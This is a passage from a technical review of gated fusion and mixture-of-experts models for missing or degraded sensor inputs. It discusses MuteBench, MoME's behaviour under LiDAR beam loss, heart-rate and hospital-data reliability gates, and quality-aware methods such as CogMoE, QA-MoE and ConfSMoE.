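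The removal rate also determines how often a model trains on inputs with several missing channels. *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026) describes a detector with eight sensor channels, each of which has a 20% chance of being removed from a training example. About 83% of the examples then lack at least one channel, but only about 6% lack four or more. If each channel later fails half the time, 64% of the inputs will lack four or more.

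### Mixtures of experts in MuteBench

In the studies above, designers mostly test their own systems, which they built to handle missing sensors. *MuteBench* is more independent. It compares six existing models on nine medical datasets, with over 390,000 samples of signals such as heart recordings, sleep measurements and intensive-care data. It either removes each channel with a probability of 20% or 50%, or cuts gaps in every channel that add up to 20% or 50% of its length. It also tests the models on complete data and runs every test three times, for a total of 810 runs.

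The benchmark sorts the models into three families. CLIMB and MIRA are "channel-independent" models, which are meant to process channels separately before combining them. ShaSpec splits its features into those that all channels share and those specific to one channel. Flex-MoE, FuseMoE and Maestro are mixtures of experts. The table averages the published losses in AUROC over the nine datasets.

| Family | 20% of channels missing | 50% of channels missing | Gaps covering 50% |
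|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtures of experts | 0.028 | 0.068 | 0.036 |
| Channel-independent | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.028 |
| Shared and specific features | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.015 |

The mixtures of experts lost the most in 16 of MuteBench's 18 comparisons, which cover nine datasets at two rates of missing channels. This may not contradict the good results for MoME and SimMLM, because the experts in MuteBench mostly aren't tied to individual sensors. FuseMoE, for example, mixes information from all the channels before it reaches the experts, so no choice of expert can exclude a particular channel. MuteBench also reports no gate weights, so it can't show whether routing caused the losses.

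A model with a large loss can still outperform the others. With half the channels missing, a mixture of experts had the highest AUROC on five of the nine datasets, although on one of them its lead was only 0.002. ShaSpec's small average loss is partly misleading, because on one intensive-care dataset it predicted the same class for nearly every patient and so had little accuracy to lose.

An earlier version of MuteBench, with about 125,000 samples, called architecture family the strongest predictor of robustness. The current version claims only that size alone doesn't explain the differences. In a statistical model of the results, family explained a further 7% of the variation after accounting for size, and size explained a further 3.2% after accounting for family. The correlation between size and robustness was −0.03, but it was probably calculated from just six points, because using one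 average per model gives the same figure. The families are also hard to separate, because MIRA counts as channel-independent but contains routed experts.

To check the effect of size, MuteBench retrained one model from each family on two datasets, with roughly equal numbers of parameters. With missing data, ShaSpec had the highest AUROC and Flex-MoE the lowest on average, but Flex-MoE was also the worst on complete data. When half the channels were missing, its AUROC fell by 0.052 on the heart recordings and did not fall on the other dataset, where the other two models each lost more than 0.06. These results are therefore better evidence for ranking the models by accuracy than by robustness.

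In most of these tests, the models had trained with the same rate of missing data they were later tested on. One smaller test is closer to a sudden failure because channels were removed only after training. Models trained on one set of heart recordings were given a new final layer, fitted to complete recordings from another source, and were then tested with half the channels removed. AUROC fell by 0.071 for Flex-MoE, 0.033 for CLIMB and 0.013 for ShaSpec.

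MuteBench also gives evidence on how far random removal protects a model. Maestro raises its removal rate during training to a maximum of 40%. On a dataset of daily activities, its AUROC fell from 0.956 to 0.931 with 20% of channels missing and to 0.864 with 50% missing. The other five models, which were trained at the tested rate, lost at most 0.057 in the 50% test, compared with Maestro's 0.092. This fits the earlier version's conclusion that the protection extends only to the highest rate used in training. But on one set of heart recordings, Maestro lost only 0.035 at 50%, about half as much as the other two mixtures of experts. MuteBench also didn't test rates between 20% and 50%, so its results can't show a limit at 40%. It is safer to train a model on losses as severe as those it may face.

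Filling in missing channels worked worse than leaving them out. When MuteBench used a generative model to reconstruct absent channels in the same heart recordings, the average AUROC fell for all three classifiers tested, by 0.006 to 0.028. But reconstruction helped when a channel was present with gaps, because the generative model then had some real signal to work from.

### When part of the sensor still works

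MoME's router was not trained on partial failures. Park and colleagues argue that it can handle them anyway, because it uses only the small region around each query. This makes sense when the LiDAR's view is limited to 120°. There are then no LiDAR points behind the car, so within the router's window the fault looks exactly like the complete loss it was trained on. Mud that hides part of a camera image causes a similar local loss.

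Losing beams is different, because it thins out the data everywhere. Park and colleagues' supplement reports MoME's mAP as the number of beams falls:

| LiDAR beams | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 1 | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mAP | 71.2 | 62.7 | 60.0 | 55.0 | 30.5 | 42.5 |

MoME did 12 points worse with one beam than with no LiDAR. If the router had sent every query to the camera decoder, MoME would presumably have scored about 42. The supplement doesn't give the router's choices for this test, but a few scattered points were probably enough to make the LiDAR look usable. CMT also did worse with one beam (25.9) than with none (38.3).

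In simulated fog, the router sent 99% of queries to the decoder that uses both sensors, compared with 94% on intact data. That may have been the right routing, since MoME still scored 67.9, slightly more than CMT's 66.3. But the fog results are no evidence of a gate refusing degraded data. *SARFusion* (2026), which describes a later camera-LiDAR detector, makes the related criticism that many earlier systems concentrate on predefined corruptions or the failure of a whole sensor.

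## Do gates notice sensors that still deliver data, but bad data?

MoME did worse with one LiDAR beam than with no LiDAR at all, perhaps because its router treated a few scattered points as output from a working sensor. Two 2026 studies, by Krishnan and Janakiraman on heart rate and by Palo and colleagues on hospital data, looked at this problem more directly by recording the weights while a stream got worse in steps. Both concluded that learned weights don't reliably follow the quality of a stream that is still delivering data. The evidence is weaker than it first looks, because several of the faults did little harm.

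### Heart-rate gates that barely moved

Krishnan and Janakiraman used artificial signals because no public recordings show an ECG and an optical pulse signal (PPG) deteriorating separately and by known amounts. For each eight-second window, a simulator drew a heart rate between 50 and 110 beats per minute and generated both signals to match. Each signal then got one of four quality levels, from clean to severely degraded, covering all 16 combinations. In two further conditions, one sensor was missing and the other was clean. The models trained on 792 windows.

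All eight models used the same kind of network to turn a signal into 64 numbers, and they differed only in what they did next. Two used a single sensor, three combined the sensors by a rule that stayed fixed after training, one used attention, and two had a softmax gate. Both gates received the features from both sensors. One also received a flag for whether the rhythm was physically plausible and a signal-quality index for each sensor, which measures how closely the heartbeats in a window resemble one another.

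| Condition | ECG weight, gate without the index | ECG weight, gate with the index |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals clean | 0.738 | 0.975 |
| ECG severely degraded, PPG clean | 0.743 | 0.980 |
| ECG missing | 0.009 | 0.015 |
| PPG missing | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When one sensor was missing, both gates gave more than 98% of the weight to the other. But severe noise in the ECG raised its weight by 0.005 when it should have lowered it. Over all test windows, the correlation between the ECG's weight and its advantage in signal quality was about 0.7. Without the missing-sensor windows, it fell to 0.24 for the gate that received no direct measure of signal quality and 0.10 for the gate that did, so the measure did not help the gate follow quality. Krishnan and Janakiraman conclude that detecting a missing sensor and judging the quality of a working one are separate problems.

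As mentioned earlier, the models' heart rate errors did not differ significantly, so it remains unclear which model is best. But this doesn't cast doubt on the finding that the weights were flat.

### Was there a reason to shift the weight?

A gate should move weight away from a noisy ECG only if the noise makes the ECG less useful. On average, the noise did no visible harm to the ECG-only model. The quality index fell by only 0.04 at the most severe noise level, compared with 0.8 when the ECG was missing.

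The errors of the single-sensor models give a rough estimate of how far the weights should have moved. The earlier formula for two experts with independent errors gives a best ECG weight of v₂/(v₁ + v₂), with v₁ for the ECG and v₂ for the PPG. Squaring the average errors in the table gives numbers roughly proportional to v₁ and v₂.

| Condition | ECG-only error | PPG-only error | Estimated best ECG weight |
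|---|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 1.86 | 1.49 | 0.39 |
| ECG degraded | 1.52 | 1.38 | 0.45 |
| PPG degraded | 1.41 | 1.92 | 0.65 |
| Both degraded | 1.43 | 2.13 | 0.69 |
| ECG missing | 14.34 | 1.47 | 0.01 |
| PPG missing | 1.48 | 15.02 | 0.99 |

When a sensor is missing, the estimated best weights almost match the weights the gates assigned. Degrading the ECG barely changes the best weight. Degrading the PPG raises the best ECG weight by about 0.25 (from 0.45 to 0.69 if the ECG is also degraded), but the gate without the index kept its ECG weight between 0.74 and 0.77 throughout, so it failed to make this adjustment.

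It missed very little, though. By the same estimate, the best fixed weight for all windows with both sensors present is 0.63, with an average error of about 1.17 beats per minute. A perfect gate switching between the four best weights would have an error of about 1.15. Training adjusts a gate only as far as doing so reduces the error, and a gain of 0.02 or 0.03 beats per minute is tiny compared with the differences between training runs.

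This estimate treats the gates as if they mixed predictions, when they actually mix features. It also averages over the three levels of severity, which could hide harm at the worst one. The attention model shows some sign of this. Its error rose to 2.15 when the ECG was severely degraded, while the PPG-only model had an error of 1.45 on the same windows. A gate that dropped the ECG there might have done better, although this condition had only about 18 test windows.

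The narrow range of the quality index may also explain why it didn't help. The index falls by 0.8 between a clean ECG and a missing one, while the gap between the gate's two scores has to change by about 7.8 to lower the ECG's weight from 0.975 to 0.015. If the gap changed in proportion to the index, severe noise would lower the weight only to 0.96. A gate could learn to react much more strongly to small drops in the index, but almost nothing in these data would train it to do so.

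Partial damage is often less harmful than total loss in real medical data too. In *MuteBench*, removing whole channels reduced accuracy more than cutting gaps in them did on seven of the nine datasets. Near-constant weights can also be as good as varying ones on undamaged data. *RollingQ* (2025), a study of models that combine sound and video, reports an accuracy of 67.0 with attention-based weights that should adapt to each input, compared with 68.0 with fixed weights. It attributes the shortfall to attention that has stopped adapting.

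### A flat weight and a falling influence

Both heart-rate gates mix features, so a sensor's influence depends on both its weight and the size of its features. *Contribution Weights* (2026), an analysis of language-model attention, adds that direction matters because features that point the same way reinforce each other.

Suppose the gate gives the ECG a weight of 0.74 and the PPG a weight of 0.26, and both feature vectors have a magnitude of 10. The ECG then contributes a vector of magnitude 7.4 and the PPG one of 2.6. If noise shrinks the ECG's feature vector to a magnitude of 3, its contribution drops to 2.2, which is less than the PPG's, even though the gate's weights haven't changed. The network has reduced its reliance on the ECG through the feature extractor rather than the gate.

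In practice, a large weight can have little effect on a model's output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) discusses BERT, a language model that gives large attention weights to the markers between sentences. Changing those weights hardly affects BERT's predictions, probably because the vectors they multiply are very small.

The attention model in the heart-rate study is another example, though Krishnan and Janakiraman don't present it as one. It treats each sensor's features as a single item, and a softmax over one item always gives a weight of 1, so its attention weights are constant, although the paper describes them as varying with the input. Even without an adjustable weight for either sensor, the model had the lowest overall error, 1.66 beats per minute, compared with 2.06 and 1.99 for the two gates. With a sensor missing, its error was about 3, while the three models with fixed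 rules had errors between 5.8 and 7.3. It had evidently learned to limit the effect of a dead sensor without a gate.

*Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026) tested a gate on artificial data in which one stream sometimes didn't match the others. The gate gave less weight to whichever stream was unreliable, but the paper warns that mean weights are hard to interpret because they combine different decisions for different inputs. A flat average in the heart-rate study could likewise hide shifts in individual windows, though given the low correlations, those shifts would have had little to do with signal quality.

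### Hospital data with unfamiliar faults

Palo and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, used real patient data and faults that their models had never encountered in training. Their first task was to detect an enlarged heart from a chest X-ray, an ECG and 50 laboratory tests. They trained on 4,232 cases and tested on 1,918. In each test they corrupted one stream at three levels:

- They blurred the X-ray and added noise to it.
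- They added random noise to the ECG, with a standard deviation of 0.05, 0.15 or 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1.
- They blended the laboratory values with random numbers, which made up 25%, 60% or 100% of the result.

Their model is the product of experts described earlier, in which a reliability weight r between 0 and 1 scales down each stream's precision. The table shows the corrupted stream's average reliability in one trained copy of the model and the AUROC averaged over five copies. The last column gives the AUROC when the model didn't receive that stream.

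| Corrupted stream | Measure | Clean | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Stream removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory tests | Reliability | 0.366 | 0.304 | 0.196 | 0.107 | – |
| | AUROC | 0.7583 | 0.7645 | 0.7678 | 0.7687 | 0.7655 |
| ECG | Reliability | 0.447 | 0.396 | 0.357 | 0.513 | – |
| | AUROC | 0.7583 | 0.7576 | 0.7553 | 0.7447 | 0.7278 |
| X-ray | Reliability | 0.554 | 0.560 | 0.565 | 0.570 | – |
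| | AUROC | 0.7583 | 0.7584 | 0.7570 | 0.7574 | 0.6853 |

The laboratory results are the best evidence in either study that a weight can follow gradual damage. The fault was also hard to spot, because a random number between 0 and 1 is an ordinary result for any single test when each laboratory value is a percentile, as it is according to *Contrasting with Symile* (2024), which introduced the dataset. The model probably reacted to odd combinations, such as two tests that normally rise together but no longer did.

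But the falling weight doesn't explain the steady accuracy. The model did slightly better with no laboratory tests than with genuine ones, so it lost nothing useful when random numbers replaced them. A version without reliability weights wasn't harmed either, with an AUROC of 0.7207 on clean data and 0.7282 with entirely random laboratory values.

Blurring the X-rays didn't lower their weights, nor should it have. Removing the X-ray, the most valuable stream, lowered the AUROC to 0.6853, but blurring it made almost no difference. An enlarged heart shows mainly in its size and outline, which are still visible after a moderate blur.

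The ECG is the troubling case. Its reliability score fell as noise increased from mild to moderate, then jumped to 0.513 at the most severe level, higher than for a clean ECG. Accuracy was also worst at that level. Palo and colleagues call this a failure, and a gate that rates a very noisy ECG as more reliable than a clean one is not measuring signal quality.

It is less clear whether the higher weight did any damage. The model had an AUROC of 0.7447 with the severely noisy ECG and 0.7278 without any ECG, so a gate that refused the noisy signal completely would have made the predictions worse. The best weight was presumably somewhere between zero and the clean value. Testing the model with the ECG's reliability held at 0.447 would show how much the jump hurt the predictions.

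A comparison of two simpler models suggests that learned reliability weights can make a model more sensitive to noise. Neither model was trained with missing streams, and only one had reliability weights. Severe ECG noise lowered the AUROC from 0.7246 to 0.6950 in the model with weights and from 0.7207 to 0.7119 in the model without them. This evidence is tentative because each model's results on clean data varied by about 0.015 between training runs.

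### Why training can't separate reliability from variance

It is tempting to read r as the model's opinion of a sensor, but ordinary training gives it no such meaning. The fusion formulas contain r and the expert's precision τ only as a product, which Palo and colleagues call the effective precision:

p = r τ

Changing r and τ without changing p leaves the fused curve, the prediction and the loss the same, so the loss doesn't determine how p is split between them. The gradients show this too, since a 1% increase in either r or τ raises p by 1% and has the same effect on the loss. How training divides a change in p between the two depends on the networks that compute them and on those networks' random initial weights.

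Suppose two models respond to a noisy ECG by reducing its effective precision from 0.2 to 0.05:

| | Reliability r | Precision τ | Effective precision r τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, clean ECG | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model A, noisy ECG | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Model B, clean ECG | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Model B, noisy ECG | 0.125 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

If the experts' means are also the same, the two models make identical predictions for every patient. Someone who looked only at r would conclude that only model B had detected the noise. In the real model, a single r applies to all 32 features of a stream, while each feature has its own τ. This constrains the model slightly, but it can still multiply r by any factor and divide all 32 precisions by the same factor, as long as r stays below 1 and the variances stay within the program's limits.

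More training data of the same kind wouldn't solve this, because the two splits fit every example equally well. Distinguishing them requires information beyond the task, such as labels for how corrupted each input is. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) makes the same point about a wider class of models that learn uncertainty without such labels. These models have to rely on indirect signs, such as the variance of their own output, which may not reflect how reliable a prediction is.

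Looking at the product, effective precision, avoids the ambiguity. For the laboratory tests, its average fell from 0.140 to 0.027, so the model did discount them. For the ECG, it fell from 0.123 to 0.112 and 0.108, then rose to 0.230 at the severest level. The jump in reliability at that level is therefore not a side effect of how the model split the product, since the variance fell as the reliability rose. The noisiest ECGs had almost twice the effective precision of clean ones.

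These figures also help explain why accuracy changed so little, since neither the laboratory tests nor the ECG had much influence to begin with. For clean data, the total precision is 1.829. The prior contributes 1 and the X-ray an effective 0.566, while the laboratory tests supply about 8% of the total and the ECG about 7%. These shares are approximate because they are averaged over features and patients. Severe corruption cut the laboratory tests' share to about 2% and raised the ECG's to about 12%.

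The network that computes r receives only the expert's mean and variance, so r can't react to a fault that changes neither.

### Faults that did real harm

Palo and colleagues' second task, predicting death within 48 hours, is a better test because the corruption clearly made predictions worse. The data covered 6,486 patients and had four streams: structured records, physiological measurements over time, chest X-rays and text. Other networks had already turned each stream into lists of numbers. The corruption set about 10%, 30% or 50% of the numbers in one stream to zero, then added noise to all of them.

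The model's AUROC was 0.8694 on clean data, 0.8674 under mild corruption and 0.8422 under severe corruption, averaged over the four streams. Damage to the structured records and physiological measurements did the most harm. The reliabilities hardly reacted:

| Stream | Reliability, clean | Reliability, severely corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Structured records | 0.951 | 0.944 |
| Physiological measurements | 0.915 | 0.922 |
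| X-ray | 0.887 | 0.888 |
| Text | 0.888 | 0.892 |

Losing half the numbers in a stream lowered the effective precision of the structured records by only 5%, from 7.8 to 7.4, mostly because their variance rose.

This is stronger evidence than the heart-rate study that a gate can fail to notice bad data, but even here, leaving out the corrupted stream wouldn't have helped much on average. The model's AUROC averaged 0.8430 when one of the four streams was missing and left out, compared with 0.8422 when one was severely corrupted. To beat both figures, a gate would have to keep what was still useful in the damaged stream and discount the rest, which is harder than detecting that something is wrong.

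MuteBench also tested *Flex-MoE* (2024), a mixture of experts for patients with any combination of available streams. On this task, it did slightly better under corruption than Palo and colleagues' model. Its AUROC fell from 0.8687 on clean data to an average of 0.8589 under corruption, while theirs fell from 0.8694 to 0.8558. All the models received the same corrupted inputs, but the gap of 0.003 is smaller than the variation between training runs. On the enlarged-heart task, Palo and colleagues' model did better, with 0.7590 to Flex-MoE's 0.7501.

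Flex-MoE's small advantage doesn't show that its router detected the corruption. The router receives a record of which streams are present, and that record is the same whether a stream is clean or corrupted. It also receives the features, so it could in principle have responded to corruption in them, but only its choice of experts would show whether it did.

### Gates that do follow gradual damage

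Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Dynamic Multimodal Fusion*, found a pattern similar to the ECG's in a model that recognises emotions from a face and a voice, and sets each stream's weight from the variance of its features. As they added noise to the images, the visual weight stayed almost fixed at low noise levels and was still considerable at very high ones. They argue that small amounts of noise barely affect the variance, while extreme noise makes the features collapse, so the variance no longer reflects the noise level. Such a collapse could explain why the variance of the severely noisy ECGs fell when it should have risen.

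Wei and colleagues then trained a small network to estimate how much noise they had added. When this estimate controlled the visual weight, the weight fell smoothly as noise increased and approached zero at high noise levels. With half the data noisy, the complete system was right 67.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% without the noise estimator.

*Uncertainty-Aware Crossmodal Fusion for Classification of Animal Behavior* (2026) describes another model trained with noise. It combines a sound's waveform with its spectrogram. When the sound is clean, the weights on the two inputs stay near 0.5. In one example, noise enters one input after 0.6 seconds, and the weight shifts to the other.

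The clearest case comes from underwater robotics, where Alam (2026), in *Robust Cross-Modal Foundation Model Perception for Underwater Robots under Degraded Visual Conditions*, combined a camera with sonar to recognise five kinds of object in a test pool. Alam darkened, tinted, clouded and blurred the camera images at four levels of severity and left the sonar unchanged. Alam trained one softmax gate only on clean images and another on all levels. Neither gate received the severity level as an input. The scores are balanced accuracy, the share of objects recognised in each class, averaged over the classes.

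| Images | Camera alone | Gate trained on clean images | Gate trained on all levels | Sonar weight in the gate trained on all levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.621 | 0.621 | 0.634 | 0.142 |
| Mildly degraded | 0.650 | 0.661 | 0.674 | 0.136 |
| Moderately degraded | 0.610 | 0.701 | 0.674 | 0.171 |
| Severely degraded | 0.495 | 0.501 | 0.644 | 0.291 |
| Extremely degraded | 0.461 | 0.375 | 0.615 | 0.413 |

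Here the fault did reduce the camera-only model's accuracy, and the gate responded by shifting weight to sonar. The sonar weight followed this loss of accuracy more closely than it followed the severity of the fault. It was lowest for mildly degraded images, where the camera-only model did best, and it rose with each drop in that model's accuracy. The camera kept 59% of the weight at the worst level, which seems reasonable, since sonar alone scored only 0.358, still less than the camera.

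The gate trained on clean images did worse than the camera alone at the worst level, so having a gate and a healthy second sensor wasn't enough. Alam attributes the difference between the two gated models to training with changing image quality. But that training also adapted the layers around the gate, including the final classifier, to bad images. The camera-only classifier seems not to have been trained this way, so part of the improvement from 0.461 to 0.615 might have been possible without sonar. The test set was also small, and at the worst level the better gated model corrected only eight of the camera-only model's mistakes.

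## Which extra signals help a gate judge its inputs?

Alam's better gate learned to shift weight from the camera to the sonar without any direct measure of image quality. Designers can also give a gate an extra signal about the state of its inputs. Five papers from 2026 each use a different one: a measurement of the raw signal, a predicted uncertainty, an expert's confidence in the right answer, the agreement among experts, and the output of a separate fault detector. The fairest test of such a signal compares the model with a copy that lacks only that signal.

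### Measured signal quality

*CogMoE* (Shah, Wen and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether a driver's mental workload is high or low. In its main dataset, 21 people drove in a simulator while sensors recorded brain activity (EEG), heart activity (ECG), skin conductance and gaze. About 45% of the ten-second segments were clean, 35% contained bursts of noise, and 20% were missing part or all of a channel.

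For each stream m, a program computes a quality score:

q_m = SNR_m × (1 − share of values missing) × autocorrelation_m

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the variance of the signal divided by the estimated variance of the noise. Autocorrelation measures how closely a signal resembles itself a moment later, so it is high for a smooth signal and near zero for random noise. An ECG with an SNR of 20, 10% of its values missing and an autocorrelation of 0.8 scores 20 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 14.4. If noise cuts the SNR to 5 and the autocorrelation to 0.4, the score falls to 1.8.

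The program normalises the scores into a list q, which the gate receives along with the fused features z:

g_k = exp(W_k [z; q]) / Σ_j exp(W_j [z; q])

Here [z; q] is the two lists joined together, and W_k holds the learned coefficients for expert k.

CogMoE has one expert for clean data, one for noisy data, and one for data that an earlier stage has filled in. None is tied to a sensor, and all three receive the same z, in which the streams are already mixed. If the ECG electrodes come loose, the gate can move weight from the clean-data expert to the noisy-data expert, but both still receive the ECG's noise. The attention layers before the gate may reduce the ECG's influence, but the quality score doesn't control them.

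CogMoE's results suggest that the model can't always ignore an unhelpful stream. Its accuracy was 92.1% with ECG alone and 88.0% with skin conductance alone, but only 82.4% with both. A model that could ignore the weaker stream should have stayed near 92%. Shah and colleagues attribute the drop to overlapping information or different kinds of noise.

With all four streams, CogMoE reached 94.5%. A version with one ordinary network in place of the gate and experts reached 86.1%, and a version with one expert per sensor reached 89.8%. Both of these versions also lacked CogMoE's special training losses, so neither comparison isolates the effect of the quality score.

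Another experiment varied the number of experts. With a single expert, the gate's weight is always 1, so the quality score has no effect, yet accuracy was still 91.4%. By this measure, the two extra experts and the quality-guided gate together add only about three points. Shah and colleagues also report a 9.2-point loss when they used only the clean-data expert, perhaps because they disabled the others after training. A cleaner test of the quality score would keep the whole model and shuffle the scores among the segments. All these accuracies may be too high because segments from the same driver appear in both the training and test data.

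Shah and colleagues also added noise to some test data and masked some streams. The gate then used the noisy-data expert more for noisy inputs and the third expert more for masked ones, but they don't report weights at different noise levels. Overall, the three experts handled 35%, 33% and 32% of the samples. That even split says little about the gate's judgement, because training includes a penalty for uneven use:

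penalty = Σ (average weight of expert k − 1/3)²

The penalty prevents one expert from taking over, but it also pulls the weights away from the true mix of clean and noisy data. If every segment in a training batch were clean, ideal routing would send them all to the clean-data expert, and the penalty would be at its maximum of 0.67. But without the penalty, that expert handled 81% of the samples and accuracy fell by 7.3 points.

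A measured score can also miss faults that its formula doesn't cover. Slow drift has high autocorrelation because it is smooth, and its variance may count as signal, so a drifting sensor could score higher than a healthy one. Normalisation could also hide faults. Shah and colleagues don't specify whether it divides each score by the sum of all the scores, but if it does, four equally bad streams produce the same q as four equally good ones. Even with a measured score, a gate may not respond to degradation. In the heart-rate study, the quality index didn't help the gate follow gradual noise.

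### Uncertainty predicted from the features

A network can learn to predict how uncertain a stream is, instead of measuring quality with a fixed formula. UMoE, a 2023 method for combining camera and LiDAR detections, gave each sensor's expert that sensor's detections and an estimate of their uncertainty. A gate then set the fusion weights from the experts' outputs.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *QA-MoE*, apply a similar idea to judging how positive or negative a speaker is from words, voice and face. For each stream, one layer computes a mean for every feature and another computes a variance. The stream's reliability is

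r_m = 1/(1 + average variance)

so an average variance of 0.25 gives a reliability of 0.8, and an average variance of 4 gives 0.2. The stream then contributes

y_m = r_m × (weighted sum of the experts' outputs) + (1 − r_m) × P

where P is a learned list of numbers that is the same for every input. As reliability falls, P replaces the experts' outputs, much as the prior takes over in Palo and colleagues' product of experts. All three streams' reliabilities can fall together, but even then the model doesn't abstain. The fusion layer receives P from every stream and produces a default prediction.

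Zhu and colleagues don't label the noisy inputs. They corrupt the training data at random levels and use a loss that allows for uncertainty:

loss = ½ e^(−s) (t − y)² + ½ s

Here t is the true sentiment, y is the prediction, and s is the logarithm of the predicted variance. If the squared error is 4, raising s from 0 to 1.39 reduces the loss from 2 to 1.19. If the squared error is 0.01, the same change increases the loss from 0.005 to 0.69. Training therefore raises s only where errors tend to be large.

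Zhu and colleagues argue that this pressure also raises the variance of noisy streams and so lowers their reliability. But the link is indirect, because the model computes s from the fused features and the streams' variances don't appear in the loss. The level of r also isn't fixed, because halving r for every input and changing each expert's output from E to 2E − P would leave y_m the same. As with Palo and colleagues' reliability weights, only experiments can show whether r follows quality.

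On CMU-MOSI, a set of opinion videos, the rank correlation between r and the level of corruption was −0.87, where −1 would mean that reliability always falls as corruption rises. Average error was also lower when r was higher. On a sentiment scale from −3 to 3, it was 1.42 when r was below 0.2 and 0.58 when r was at least 0.8. A threshold on r might therefore work as a rule for abstaining, though Zhu and colleagues didn't try one. They also don't explain how they combined the reliabilities of the three streams for this analysis.

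The correlation is the best evidence among the five papers that a weight can follow the severity of corruption. But Zhu and colleagues give one figure for noise and missing data together, and missing streams can inflate such a correlation. The tests also used the same kinds of corruption as training, namely random noise added to audio and visual features, and blanked-out words.

Part of the response may come from the formula rather than from learning. The variance layer passes a number x through the function log(1 + eˣ), which curves upwards, so random noise in x raises the average result. At x = 0 the result is 0.69. If noise makes x equal to 2 half the time and −2 the other half, the average rises to 1.13, and r drops from 0.59 to 0.47. A steady bias in x, however, could just as easily raise r as lower it.

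Removing QA-MoE's quality gate raised its average error from 0.525 to 0.884 and lowered its accuracy at classifying clips as positive or negative from 88.8% to 76.2%. This is by far the largest effect of any signal in this section, and it is suspiciously large. MMA, a rival mixture of experts with no quality score, had an error of only 0.688 after the same training on corrupted data, so removing the gate seems to have damaged QA-MoE in other ways besides depriving it of the quality score.

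It is also unclear how corrupted the test data were. In classifying sentiment into seven levels, the full model scored 54.5%, exactly its score on clean data in another table. That table covers 64 combinations of noise and missing data, and the model scored lower on every corrupted combination, including 44.6% at a noise level of 0.3 with 20% of streams missing. When MMA was trained on clean data, its scores in a supposedly mixed test also matched its published scores on clean data.

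In a separate comparison at seven noise levels, QA-MoE had an average error of 0.642, against 0.661 for SAM-LML, the best competing method. That gap is much smaller than the one in the ablation, and Zhu and colleagues used a single random seed throughout.

### An expert's confidence in the right answer

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Gating Mechanism in Sparse MoE*, present ConfSMoE, whose gate weights estimate how likely the model is to be right. They designed it partly to prevent expert collapse, in which a few experts process nearly all the inputs. ConfSMoE uses two experts from a shared pool for each token. In such a pool, collapse comes from the feedback loop described earlier, in which a low weight and slow learning reinforce each other.

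The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, which rewards even use of the experts. Zheng and colleagues write it as 1/H, where H is the entropy of the gate's weights. With two experts, the loss is 3.08 for weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1.44 for equal weights. The loss is the same whether or not the neglected expert is useful.

Zheng and colleagues argue that load balancing works against the task loss, because the task loss sharpens the weights while load balancing flattens them. When they trained with both losses, experts used heavily in one pass through the data were often little used in the next. But their derivation doesn't prove that the two losses always conflict, because it relies on a property of softmax's derivatives, and the direction of training also depends on the prediction error. By the gradient formula given earlier, the task loss can raise or lower any expert's weight, so it also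 evens out the weights when an even blend is more accurate.

The concern is still justified for a gate with one expert per sensor, because a load-balancing loss would push a failed camera's weight back up.

ConfSMoE instead gives each expert a small network that computes a confidence cᵢ between 0 and 1, using a sigmoid. An extra loss pulls this confidence towards p, the probability that the whole model gave to the right answer:

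loss = task loss + average of (cᵢ − p)² over the chosen experts

Once training is over, the right answer is unknown and cᵢ serves as an estimate of p. The layer's output is

h + Σ cᵢ Eᵢ(h)

where h is the token's features and Eᵢ(h) is the output of a chosen expert. Like other undivided sigmoid weights, the confidences can all be low together.

This design has two drawbacks as a way of refusing bad data. First, p is the same for every chosen expert. If the model gave the right diagnosis a probability of 0.9, both experts' confidences move towards 0.9, even if one expert contributed nothing useful. The confidence therefore reflects how easy the example is more than which expert to trust. Second, h enters the output at full strength, so the features of a corrupted stream pass unchanged to the next layer even if every confidence is zero.

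The confidence can also be wrong. If the model fits its training data so closely that p is nearly always close to 1, the confidences also approach 1 and the gate hardly distinguishes between inputs. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of calibration by changing the temperature of the model's final softmax. The average gap between confidence and accuracy varied from 6.3% to 10.9%, but the F1 score stayed between 43.1 and 44.4. So the model doesn't need very well calibrated confidence, although this could also mean that the exact confidence values don't matter much.

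They also compared different gates within the same model. The table gives AUROC for predicting death in hospital from patient records and for judging sentiment with half the streams missing.

| Gate | Hospital records | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.8513 | 0.6801 |
| Softmax with load balancing | 0.8597 | 0.6740 |
| Confidence | 0.8705 | 0.7041 |

The confidence gate was best on both tasks, beating the softmax gate by an average of 0.011 and 0.030 over three runs. The confidence gate's results varied by about 0.006 and 0.013 across those runs. On the sentiment task, the softmax gate did no better than equal weights.

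All the experiments tested missing streams, not degraded ones. ConfSMoE fills in a missing stream by averaging ten random training examples of that stream and then adding details from the streams that are present. Its confidence scores therefore apply partly to invented data.

One result suggests that the scores don't always prevent harmful combinations of inputs. On the sentiment task, the AUROC was 0.751 with video alone, 0.770 with sound alone, and 0.584 with both. Several rival models had similar drops. Zheng and colleagues suggest that sound and video may carry weakly related or even opposite information, but the pattern is odd enough that the table may contain an error.

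### Agreement among experts

Tong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CLoE*, use agreement to outline brain tumours from four types of MRI scan. Each scan has its own expert, which produces a map of tumour probabilities. The program compares two maps by their cosine similarity S, which is 1 if they have the same pattern and 0 if they don't overlap at all. An expert's agreement score is its average similarity to the other available experts:

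u_m = average of S(map m, map k) over all other available experts k

A second score, v_m, emphasises areas that probably contain tumour, because the large healthy background would otherwise dominate the comparison. A small network combines the two scores into one, and softmax converts the results into weights. Missing scans get a weight of zero.

Suppose experts A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.4 to expert C. A and B then have agreement scores of (0.9 + 0.4)/2 = 0.65, while C has 0.4. A gate that weights experts by agreement would give C less weight. That is right if movement has blurred C's scan, but wrong if A and B share a mistake.

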